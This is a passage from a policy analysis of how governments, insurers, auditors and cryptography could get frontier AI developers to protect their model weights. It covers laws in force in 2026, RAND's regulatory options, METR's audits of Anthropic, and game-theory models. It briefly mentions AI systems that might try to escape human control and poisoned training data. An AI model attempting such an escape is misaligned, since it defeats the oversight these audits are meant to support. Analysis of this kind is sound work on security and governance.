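An American safe harbour would not protect developers in Europe, where the leading ones also sell their models. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for making one. An agreement is exempt if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. Developers could argue that better security meets these conditions, but they would have to prove it.

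Joint research has its own exemption, Regulation 2023/1066. Felstead quotes the regulation's reasoning that joint research is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills. But competitors generally qualify only if their combined market share is no more than 25%, and the leading developers would probably exceed that if the Commission treated frontier models as one market. The exemption also excludes agreements that limit output.

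The Commission's 2023 guidelines allow common standards more readily. A standard normally raises no concern if anyone can help write it, the process is transparent, the standard is available on fair terms and compliance is voluntary. The draft SL5 standard is not binding, so it could probably meet the last condition. A minimum security pact could not, because its purpose is to oblige developers to comply.

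## Can governments, insurers or customers move all developers at once?

A government can order every developer to reach a minimum level of security. Rivals then don't need to make an agreement, which removes most of the competition-law problem. An order can also work where a voluntary pact would fail. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where an upgrade costs 35, a developer gains 8 by not upgrading if its rival upgrades and 17 if its rival does not. Suppose a regulator fines the developers it catches without the upgrade. If the expected fine is above 17, each developer does better to upgrade whatever its rival does. If it is between 8 and 17, a developer does better to upgrade only if it expects its rival to upgrade too. A regulator that catches one violation in four would have to set the fine above 68 to bring the expected fine above 17.

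Governments can also require upgrades that are worthwhile for the public but too expensive for developers to agree to in any pact. A common requirement slows every company it covers, so those companies can lose ground only to developers it doesn't cover.

### How other industries did it

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared the security rules and enforcement bodies for American nuclear plants, chemical sites, the power grid, health records, payment cards and government contractors. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025, though few worked at AI developers at the time. They found too little public data to tell which of these regimes produces the best security. Their lessons are mainly about whether organisations follow the rules rather than how secure they are.

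Regimes worked badly when they lacked authority, staff or independent checks. The electricity industry's standards were voluntary for years, and some companies ignored parts of them until Congress made them enforceable in 2005. The health department oversees data protection at more than a million organisations, but its investigative staff shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023 and at one point numbered 60. The Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found contractors without basic protections such as multi-factor login, and the department now requires outside assessments for many contracts.

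Nuclear power is a useful case because the public would bear most of the harm from a serious failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses every plant. Operators have to send it performance figures and report any event that could compromise security, and the NRC focuses its inspections on plants with repeated or serious problems. If it finds a violation, it can publish a notice, fine the operator, or change, suspend or revoke the licence the plant needs to run. For a hypothetical plant that earns $2 million a day, a 90-day suspension would cost the owner $180 million in revenue.

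The equivalent for an AI developer would be an order to stop training. A developer that secretly ignores controls that slow research by 20% gains 2.4 months of progress a year. If the regulator has a one in four chance of catching it each year, a suspension has to last more than 9.6 months to outweigh that gain on average. Regulators might hesitate to impose one that long. Mitch and colleagues found that most regimes use their harshest penalties sparingly and usually give an organisation time to fix the problem first.

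### RAND's options for AI

Mitch and colleagues set out four possible regimes for AI rather than recommending one. They argue that policymakers should choose mainly according to how dangerous they think the models are and how much they trust market incentives.

| Approach | Who has to comply | Strongest penalty | Security achieved, in RAND's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | All developers of high-risk models | Fines and a halt to training or release | High |
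| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want federal agencies to use their models | Loss of the authorisation | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Developers that choose to join | Loss of the certificate, with public disclosure | Medium to low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | None | Low |

Only enforced standards would reach every leading American developer. They are also closest to the requirements that Anne Neuberger, the former deputy national security adviser, called for in December 2026. In RAND's version, Congress would put an institute in the Commerce Department in charge of the standards. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations would face the strictest rules, including regular audits and test attacks by government hackers. One sample rule would require them to prevent sophisticated state attackers from reaching, copying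 or altering the weights. Taken literally, this rule would require SL5, but RAND describes the aim of such rules as roughly SL3 to SL4.

A developer that failed an inspection would get a deadline, for example 30 days for a critical flaw. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day, up to a cap of perhaps 2% of annual revenue. A company with $50 billion in revenue would reach its $1 billion cap after 198 days. That fine is much larger than the example compliance cost of $300 million a year used earlier. But a company that valued its lead at more than $1 billion might still pay it, so the power to halt training matters more than the fine.

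### What the law requires in December 2026

None of the main laws on frontier AI sets a security level for model weights. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It applies in full to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The text, in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), requires these companies to publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against both insiders and outsiders.

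A company that described SL2 protections and kept to them would comply with the law, while one that promised SL4 and delivered SL3 could face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Because the law penalizes broken promises rather than weak security, it gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. A company can also lower its own standard if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic narrowed its definition of insiders in May 2025, before the law existed, and would probably have to explain such a change publicly now.

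Even so, the law could help developers that want to coordinate. If a company puts a conditional commitment in its framework and then breaks it, the state's attorney general can sue, which gives rivals more reason to believe the commitment. The maximum fine adds little credibility because it is only 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

The law is even weaker on theft. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, although harm from a wider catastrophe counts separately. If a foreign state secretly copied a model, this law would usually not require the developer to tell anyone.

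New York came closer to setting a real standard before weakening its bill. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised the RAISE Act, as passed by New York's legislature, for requiring companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections. That wording is vague, but it would have let a court find a company's protections inadequate. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act into line with California's law, and signed them on 27 March 2026, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

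Under the amended text from the New York State Senate (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, companies must describe in detail how they protect their weights. They have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, but both states define an incident in the same narrow way. New York's financial regulator, which has policed cybersecurity at financial companies for almost a decade, will be able to write rules under the act. It could probably require more disclosure, but the act does not clearly let it impose a standard like SL4.

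The European Union goes further in specifying what developers' security must cover. Its AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to limit serious risks, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers them one way to comply. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists background checks and independent outside reviews among the code's security measures. These measures depend on a "Security Goal", according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that analysed the code. The developer sets this goal by specifying which attackers its protections should stop, so it largely chooses how strong an attacker to plan for.

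Signing the code is optional, and a company may show in other ways that it complies with the act. The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to the timetable in *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide on EU Artificial Intelligence Act, a website about the law.

| Law | In force in December 2026? | Duty on weight security | Does it set a level? | Enforcement |
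|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Describe the protections and keep to them | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, from 1 January 2027 | Describe the protections in detail and keep to them | No | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| EU AI Act, through the code | Yes | Name the attackers, then adopt fitting measures | Partly, because the developer sets the goal | Requests for information, access to models, recalls |

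There appears to be no American federal law that sets a level either. In early June 2026 the White House issued an executive order built around voluntary checks before a model's release. Days later, OpenAI and Anthropic had each proposed a federal system of compulsory testing. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that, of the two proposals, only Anthropic's would let the government block a release. OpenAI wants a federal law to override state laws, but many of the tests and definitions it would rely on do not exist yet. Khan warns that if Congress overrode state laws before these were ready, developers could spend years under neither set of rules.

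Existing contract conditions mostly protect the government's own data. Defence contractors have to safeguard defence information, and cloud companies need authorisation before they handle federal data. Mitch and colleagues note that agencies can use several frontier models through approved cloud services, so a developer can sell to agencies without applying the full set of controls to its own development systems. Attackers who breached those systems could steal or alter new models.

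### What a large customer can demand

RAND's plan for federal authorisation would close that gap by making the developer's own security a condition of sale. Models that handle personnel or financial data would need protection up to SL3. Models for law enforcement or critical infrastructure would need SL4, and those that work with Secret or Top Secret material would need SL5. An approved outside assessor would test the developer's security, and authorisation would last for a set period, such as two years. The government could introduce this through purchasing rules, without a new law from Congress.

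A profitable contract changes a developer's choice in the same way as a fine. In the two-developer model with an upgrade cost of 35, a contract worth 10 to any developer that upgrades lowers the net cost to 25, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. A contract worth more than 17 would make each developer upgrade whatever the other did.

The weakness of purchasing rules is that developers can decline the contracts. If SL5 slows all of a company's research, few contracts will be large enough to make up for it, and a government that insists on SL5 may lose access to the best models. Purchasing rules are therefore more likely to bring companies to SL4 than to SL5. They would also need to cover the systems on which a company trains its models, as RAND intends, not just the government's copy.

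### Subsidies and secret intelligence

A small subsidy can be enough if it goes to the right developer. When an upgrade costs 22, the government can pay one developer a little over 4 to upgrade first, and the other then follows without a subsidy. When it costs 35, the government has to pay both developers, a little over 8 each if they trust each other to upgrade and over 17 each if they don't.

Governments can subsidise buildings, staff vetting, or prototypes of chips that protect weights while a model runs. Mitch and colleagues also suggest having government hackers test developers' defences, a service that the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA already offer defence contractors for free. Compensating a company for slower research is much harder, because nobody can say how fast it would otherwise have moved and the company has a strong incentive to exaggerate.

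Intelligence agencies may have information about attackers that would change a developer's mind about investing in security. Suppose two developers believe that an attack on weak security succeeds 40% of the time, and an agency shows them that the true figure is 60%. Upgrading is then worth 20 instead of 18 to a developer whose competitor has not upgraded, and 45 instead of 27 to one whose competitor has. If an upgrade costs 35, this information alone changes a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, where each developer gains by upgrading if the other does. It helps if both developers hear the information from the government rather than from each other.

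Threat intelligence can have the opposite effect if it is discouraging. If developers learned that states defeat strong security 30% of the time, while weak security still fails 40% of the time, the second upgrade would be worth only 7.

People the RAND researchers interviewed complained that government warnings were sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that too many agencies were involved. Mitch and colleagues propose a single agency as the point of contact, security clearances for some of the developers' staff, and unclassified summaries for everyone else. They want developers to start by telling the government what information they need. A security team that gets more warnings than it can read might miss the important ones.

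### Liability and a shared insurer

Laws that make developers pay for the harm done with stolen models would give them a reason to take the public's losses into account. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so once the harm is large enough to bankrupt it, any further harm costs it nothing more. Compulsory insurance can help, because an insurer that would have to pay has a reason to demand precautions beforehand.

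Insurance can also make companies less careful, because they have less to lose, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when an insurer's influence outweighs this effect. Insurers can charge careless companies more, leave them to bear part of each loss, inspect them or refuse to cover them. But insurers may also underprice risk to win business, or settle for box-ticking. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders, because a company's own customers do little to punish it for those risks in advance. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although it did not fund the research.

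For frontier AI, Trout favours a narrow legal mandate that leads a few major developers to form one specialised insurer for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, it would be a mutual, owned by its customers. A developer could not meet the mandate through an insurer that it alone owns and that covers nobody else, since the developer would still bear the risk. Trout does not expect such a mutual to form unless governments intervene.

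A mutual gives its members a reason to police each other because all of them pay for one member's catastrophe. Suppose that a theft does 800 of damage to the public, as in the earlier example, and that two developers own a mutual that covers the damage and split the bill equally. Each then loses 500 if either model is stolen, 100 directly and 400 through the mutual. If one developer is already secure, its rival's upgrade is worth 135 to it (0.27 × 500), compared with 27 without the mutual. It would be willing to pay for an inspection of its rival, vote to expel it, or share a design that made the upgrade cheaper. Similarly, American law requires the operators of all the country's large reactors to contribute if a nuclear accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers.

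Under an equal split, each member still pays for only half of the public damage that its own weak security causes. If upgrading costs 150, a developer with a secure rival would stay weak, because upgrading saves it only 135. If the mutual instead charges a weak member for the whole 216 of extra expected public damage (0.27 × 800), upgrading saves that member 243, and it upgrades. The mutual therefore has to inspect its members and base their premiums on what it finds. It also has to collect confidential information from direct competitors without letting them use the inspections to learn each other's secrets.

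Insurance is better suited to theft by criminals than to theft by foreign states. If a criminal gang uses a stolen model in an attack, the victims can claim and investigators may trace the model. If a foreign state uses one to speed up its own research, there may never be a claim, so the insurer has little reason to demand protection against it. A mutual insurer would probably mainly improve defences against criminals and insiders, and a compulsory standard would still have to deal with espionage.

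### Outdated rules, small companies and foreign rivals

Security rules can go out of date quickly. The government went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants, and some plants found it no longer relevant. The programme's legal authority expired in 2023, so the government can no longer enforce it. Americans for Responsible Innovation complain that California's law also lacks a good way to stay current. A state agency must recommend changes to the law's main definitions every year from 2027, but it cannot make them itself.

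A rule stays useful for longer if it specifies which attackers a developer must be able to stop, instead of which devices it must install. If hackers improve, a developer at SL4 has to improve its defences too, even if the law doesn't change. But inspectors then have to judge whether the defences are good enough, which takes rare skills. Mitch and colleagues suggest combining fixed rules for basic controls with goals for the harder ones. That seems sensible for protecting model weights, since multi-factor login will probably still be useful in five years, but nobody knows which defences against AI-assisted hackers will be.

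Compulsory rules, like a voluntary pact, can favour large companies. Many small defence suppliers, particularly those with fewer than 50 employees, say that security requirements keep them out of government work. California exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from its framework requirement. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a well-funded start-up could train a frontier model before it sells much. Exempting even one weak developer raises the risk for all the others. It would be safer to apply the standard to every developer with a sufficiently capable model and help the small ones pay for it. Khan similarly points out that whether OpenAI's proposal protects start-ups depends on where the threshold lies and who pays for compliance, neither of which OpenAI specified.

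Foreign competition is the hardest objection to answer. American rules do not slow developers in China, and Chinese developers that publish their weights do not need to protect them from theft. If American developers are eight months ahead, controls that slow them by 20% use up the lead in 40 months, while controls that slow them by 2% take about 33 years. A government can therefore impose measures that slow development only slightly with little risk of losing the lead, but should be more careful with SL5's restrictions on daily work.

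The lead would last longer if better American security also slowed Chinese developers by leaving them less to copy. If it slowed them by 10%, the lead would shrink by only 1.2 months a year under the stricter controls and last 80 months.

Governments can also regulate foreign developers that do business in their markets. New York's act covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates in the state, wherever the company is based, and the European rules also apply to foreign companies that sell in Europe. Neither applies to a Chinese developer that sells only in China.

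## How can an auditor vouch for a developer's security without exposing it?

Whether the pressure on a developer comes from a law, an insurer or a pact with its rivals, someone has to find out how secure the developer is. The developer can't simply publish its defences, because a map of its network or a list of its monitoring rules would help a spy as much as it would help a rival judge its security. Anthropic redacts its public safety roadmap partly to avoid giving attackers too much information about its current protections. An independent auditor could instead examine the defences in confidence and publish only a conclusion.

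### Why silence does not give a weak developer away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that sellers who can cheaply prove the quality of a product will usually do so, because buyers assume the worst of those who stay silent. Suppose five developers would stop a certain kind of attack 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% of the time, and each benefits when outsiders raise their estimate of its security. If nobody offers proof, outsiders assume the average, 70%, so the best two gain by proving that they are better. Outsiders then know that the other three average 60%, so the developer at 70% gains from offering proof too. That leaves two developers averaging 55%, so the one at 60% also gains from proof. Only the weakest stays silent, and outsiders can infer from its silence that it is the weakest.

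This process stops early if proof is costly. The table starts from a situation in which all five are silent.

| Cost of proof | Developers that offer it | Outsiders' estimate of a silent developer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | The best four | 50% |
| 5 to 10 | The best three | 55% |
| 10 to 15 | The best two | 60% |
| 15 to 20 | The best one | 65% |
| Above 20 | None | 70% |

The main obstacle to proving security is that the proof can help attackers. If a developer that stops 90% of attacks publishes enough detail to prove it, attackers can study that detail, and the developer may stop only 75% by the time its rivals have read the proof. Careful and careless developers can therefore both claim to be keeping quiet for security reasons, so outsiders learn little from their silence.

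A confidential audit removes most of this excuse. Even a fee of $5 million a year would be only 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion. If developers can trust auditors to keep secrets, a developer that refuses an audit will once again look as if it has something to hide.

### What happens in a confidential audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for such audits. It proposes that outside auditors check developers' safety and security claims using information the public cannot see. Some of its contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in demand for audits.

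The developer and the auditor first sign a contract that sets out the scope of the audit and the auditor's rights. The auditor then names a small team, whose members accept strict confidentiality rules and work at the developer's offices or on monitored laptops that the developer supplies. Companies considering a merger use similar "clean teams", whose members see confidential files but stay out of decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict of interest. The auditor can also divide the work so that no outsider sees the whole system.

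An audit of weight security would have to trace every copy of the weights, including copies in backups and customers' data centres. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may guard its public service well while leaving its training computers or weight storage exposed. Auditors would therefore read the security policies, interview staff and sample the logs to check, for example, whether two people approved each request for access. Specialist hackers could run test attacks under a separate contract, but the lead auditor needs their results, because otherwise both teams could miss risks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data.

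The most sensitive evidence can stay on the developer's computers. The auditor still needs a record of what it examined and why it reached its conclusions, so that a second auditor can repeat the work. If the developer refuses access to a piece of evidence without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about it, following Grossman and Milgrom's reasoning about withheld information.

The developer may correct factual errors in the draft, and the auditor records the developer's objections. The board, the executives and sometimes a regulator get the full report. Everyone else gets a shorter version with the scope, the exclusions, the conclusions and the auditor's confidence in them.

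### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues express that confidence as an AI Assurance Level, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. These levels measure how far outsiders can rely on the auditor's conclusion, whereas RAND's security levels measure the defences themselves. An auditor could therefore conclude with very high assurance that a developer's security is very poor.

| Level | Time and access | What outsiders still take on trust | Rough cost |
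|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with selected documents and interviews | Most of what the company states | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, with internal security documents, decision records and samples of logs | That the samples are typical and the company is not deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with authority to examine any system and continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
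| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks of the hardware | That nobody has a wholly new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

For security, the biggest practical step is from AAL-1 to AAL-2, because an AAL-2 auditor can discover that staff ignore a written policy, while an AAL-1 auditor can notice only that the policy is missing. An AAL-3 auditor would directly check every important part of the developer's security. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

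A rival may not need the highest assurance. In the two-developer model, an upgrade saves a developer 18 if its rival is weak and 27 if its rival is strong. If p is the chance that the rival is strong, upgrading is worth its cost c when

18 + 9p > c

p has to exceed 44% for an upgrade that costs 22, and 89% for one that costs 26. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is strong. If an audit passes 90% of strong developers and 20% of weak ones, a pass raises the chance to 66% (0.27 ÷ 0.41), which justifies only the cheaper upgrade. If the audit passes just 3% of weak developers, a pass raises it to 93%, which justifies either upgrade. The more an upgrade costs, the harder the audit must be for a weak developer to pass. In a prisoner's dilemma, an audit would mainly show the other developers when to apply a penalty.

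### Why ordinary certificates are not enough

Companies that sell software to businesses often have two security credentials, a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period of months. To meet ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, a company assesses its own risks, selects controls and justifies leaving out any on the standard's list. A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks.

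Both are reasonable evidence that a company manages security in an orderly way. But neither specifies how strong an attacker the company must be able to stop, and neither requires an isolated network or staff vetting to government standards. The company also proposes what the assessment covers, so it could include the service its customers use and leave out the computers on which it trains new models. A developer at either SL2 or SL4 could probably obtain both credentials, so a rival learns very little from them about whether the developer could keep out a state's hackers.

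### Anthropic's rules for outside review

Anthropic has written rules for outside review of its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. It may redact material for legal reasons, to protect intellectual property or privacy, or to keep dangerous information from the public, but it must disclose that each redaction exists. Anthropic must get an outside review if the report both covers a model that crosses its threshold for automated research and is redacted so heavily that readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge the report's conclusions.

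Anthropic gives the reviewer a copy of the report, removing only what it must withhold to comply with the law or preserve its legal rights. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer assesses the report's reasoning and its redactions. It considers whether Anthropic's stated reasons for the redactions are convincing, whether the redactions balance the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether any redacted passage matters to a point on which the reviewer disagrees.

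This procedure would suit the caveats about access to weights that Anthropic redacted in August. A reviewer could tell readers whether the caveats undermine the company's claims without disclosing what they are. However, Anthropic's November announcement that it had met the threshold may not trigger the rule, because the announcement was based on expected models rather than existing ones. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, though that review may be private.

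Reviewers have been willing to criticise developers. METR (2025), its first review of this kind, found Anthropic's redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. But in May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic still gave METR much more access a few months later.

An omission can be harder to review than a redaction. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report relied heavily on non-public evidence but contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. METR did not assess whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. A security auditor should therefore begin with its own list of questions, since a company can avoid redacting information by never including it in the report.

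### What METR could and could not publish

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. It has promised to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments can support such embedded evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence.

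METR's first major report under this arrangement was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. Its staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

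METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR had weaker rights when Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a different part of the August report for it in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review, although it made no redactions.

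The public learned something from METR's access even without seeing the evidence. Anthropic's public report in August said AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it called exceeding two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. If a developer described its security as "broadly in line with SL4", an auditor could likewise check that description against private evidence and suggest more informative wording.

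Some readers need more than a conclusion. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a letter from the chair of a House of Commons committee, Byrne (2026) accepts that Anthropic may have good reasons not to publish the redacted material. Byrne still asks for a confidential copy of the full report by 11 December, because Anthropic had declined to give the committee one. The same problem will arise with security audits, because a government may want to know which attackers could get in, but each extra copy of that information could be stolen.

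METR had deep access but was studying research speed, not protection against theft. RAND reviewed security but, according to Anthropic, had no access to the company's internal systems. A useful security audit would need to examine protection against theft with access as deep as METR's.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks people are proposing audits before the science can support them. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so outsiders would have to trust an auditor's judgement without seeing the reasoning behind it, and nobody could use that judgement to develop better standards. This objection is weaker for security, where auditors can at least check whether a security measure exists and works. It becomes stronger at SL4 and SL5, because experts disagree about which measures would stop a state.

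### Who pays the auditor?

An auditor that depends on a developer's money has reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors missed enormous frauds, as warnings about audit firms that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm that audited only six frontier developers and charged them equally would get about 17% of its fees from each, which is above both thresholds.

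METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although it used free access to the company's models. In August, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, which makes fees from developers less important to it. But it still needs developers' permission to look inside their companies. An auditor that expects to lose its access after a harsh report may soften the report even if the developer isn't paying for it.

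A better arrangement would be for all developers to pay into a common fund and for a third party, such as a regulator or a mutual insurer, to choose the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want the industry to make progress on alternatives to direct payment by the end of 2026. They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, and require a waiting period before people move between an auditor and a company it audits. These rules are awkward because many of the best-qualified people hold shares in an AI company, so Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees do narrow technical tasks but not lead the audit.

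### Auditors as targets

An auditor that knows how several developers protect their weights is itself a valuable target. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used it to run up a large bill. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake, but they failed. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case. It called both incidents near misses and increased its spending on security.

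On RAND's scale, breaching SL2 security takes roughly a thousandth of the money that breaching SL4 does. If a developer at SL4 lets an auditor at SL2 take home a diagram of its network, an attacker may be able to steal it far more cheaply from the auditor. Auditors should therefore leave such documents with the developer and protect their own notes to the standard they are checking the developer against.

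### Clean tests and old results

A test attack can prove that a developer has a security hole but can't rule one out. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a developer has a serious hole, and a test team would find it half the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance of a hole falls to 43% (0.3 ÷ 0.7). A second clean test by an independent team lowers it to 27%, and a third to 16%. The tests help less if every team uses the same methods, since they will all miss the same holes.

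Test teams also have far less money than the strongest attackers. An AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million, about the budget of the criminal syndicate in RAND's SL3, while a top-priority state operation could cost $1 billion. Auditors can make up for some of this gap by starting inside the network with its plans, and government hackers could help with the rest. Even so, a clean test is much better evidence that a developer meets SL3 than that it meets SL5.

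Audit results also go out of date when a developer moves its weights to a new data centre, changes its software or hires a new supplier, and when attackers improve. Brundage and colleagues suggest a full security examination once or twice a year, extra reviews after major events and automatic monitoring of whatever changes fastest. The auditor's finding would lapse if an assumption behind it stopped being true.

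The right interval between audits depends partly on how tempting it is to cheat. In the earlier example of repeated dealings, with three-month periods and a discount factor of 0.8, rivals had to notice cheating within eight periods if the upgrade cost 30, three if it cost 35, and one if it cost 40. A developer that relaxes its controls the day after an annual audit has four periods before the next one. Annual audits would therefore deter cheating at a cost of 30, but audits would have to be every six months at a cost of 35 and every three months at a cost of 40. This assumes that an audit always catches the cheat, and that the developer cannot restore its controls just before the auditors arrive. Surprise visits would help prevent such last-minute fixes, as would hardware that can prove what it is running.

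### A statement that fits on one page

A rival needs to know what an auditor found and how much to trust the findings, but not how the defences work. A public statement about an imaginary developer might contain these entries.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Assets | Every copy of the weights of the developer's three most capable models |
| Finding | Meets SL3 |
| Attackers covered | Criminal groups and insiders, including staff with authorised access |
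| Assurance | AAL-2, so the auditor relied on samples and assumed no deliberate deception |
| Not examined | Training secrets and older models |
| Work done | Inspection, interviews and test attacks from inside and outside, March to May 2027 |
| Access refused | None |
| Exceptions | None that would lower the finding |
| Expiry | 30 November 2027, or earlier after a break-in or a move of the weights to a new site |
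| Independence | Paid from a common fund, with no shares held by the audit team |
| Redactions | None that affect the finding |

The entry for exceptions needs the most care. If the auditor wrote that one data centre had weak monitoring until August, attackers would know where the weakness was and how long it would last. The auditor could more safely base the published security level on the least protected copy of the weights. A serious unrepaired hole would then lower the level without revealing its location, and the auditor could raise the level once the developer had fixed it. The board would still receive the full list of exceptions.

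Publishing each developer's security level could also steer attackers towards the developer with the lowest. Rivals in a pact could reduce this risk by agreeing on a minimum level and having the auditor report only whether each member meets it. Until every member met the minimum, the auditor could share the results only with the members and their governments.

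## What can cryptography and hardware prove without trust in an auditor?

Even with surprise audits, a rival must trust the auditor's honesty and skill. For some narrow security claims, a developer can instead offer evidence that the rival can check for itself, using mathematics or equipment that both sides have examined. The main tools are cryptographic commitments, attestation, zero-knowledge proofs and neutral devices.

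Researchers have mostly studied these tools as ways to check whether countries follow agreed rules on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, describes six largely independent ways to do this. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined cheat could get round the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. Showing a rival how one company guards its weights is probably easier than accounting for a whole country's AI chips, but it uses the same basic tools.

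### Commitments: a record existed and has not changed

Changing a single character of a file completely changes its hash, the short code computed from it, and with a good hash function nobody knows how to find two files that share one. A developer can use this to commit to a record, such as a day's log of who opened the weights:

1. It adds a long random number to the record and computes the hash of the two together.
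2. It sends the hash to its rival on a known date.
3. Later, it shows the record and the random number to whoever is checking.
4. The checker recomputes the hash and compares it with the one from step 2.

A match proves that this exact record existed by that date. The rival learns nothing about the contents until step 3. Without the random number, the rival could guess at the contents of a short record, hash each guess and look for a match.

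A commitment does not prove that the record is true. But a developer that wants to lie has to do so before it knows which entries the checker will ask about. If a fraction f of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching a developer that misreports 0.1% of its records, however many records there are. Sampling is much weaker against rare events, which matters because a thief may need only one false entry. If one record in a million is false, the same 3,200 checks have about a 0.3% chance of finding a false one.

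Any developer could start committing to its logs today at little expense. Using commitments to prove how it trained a model is harder. The developer would commit to copies of the weights at intervals during training, and a checker would rerun some of the steps between them, which could expose tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 such mechanisms on a four-point scale from deployable now to speculative. It places proof of training at the third point, for mechanisms that still require research and development.

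### Attestation: a chip is running approved software

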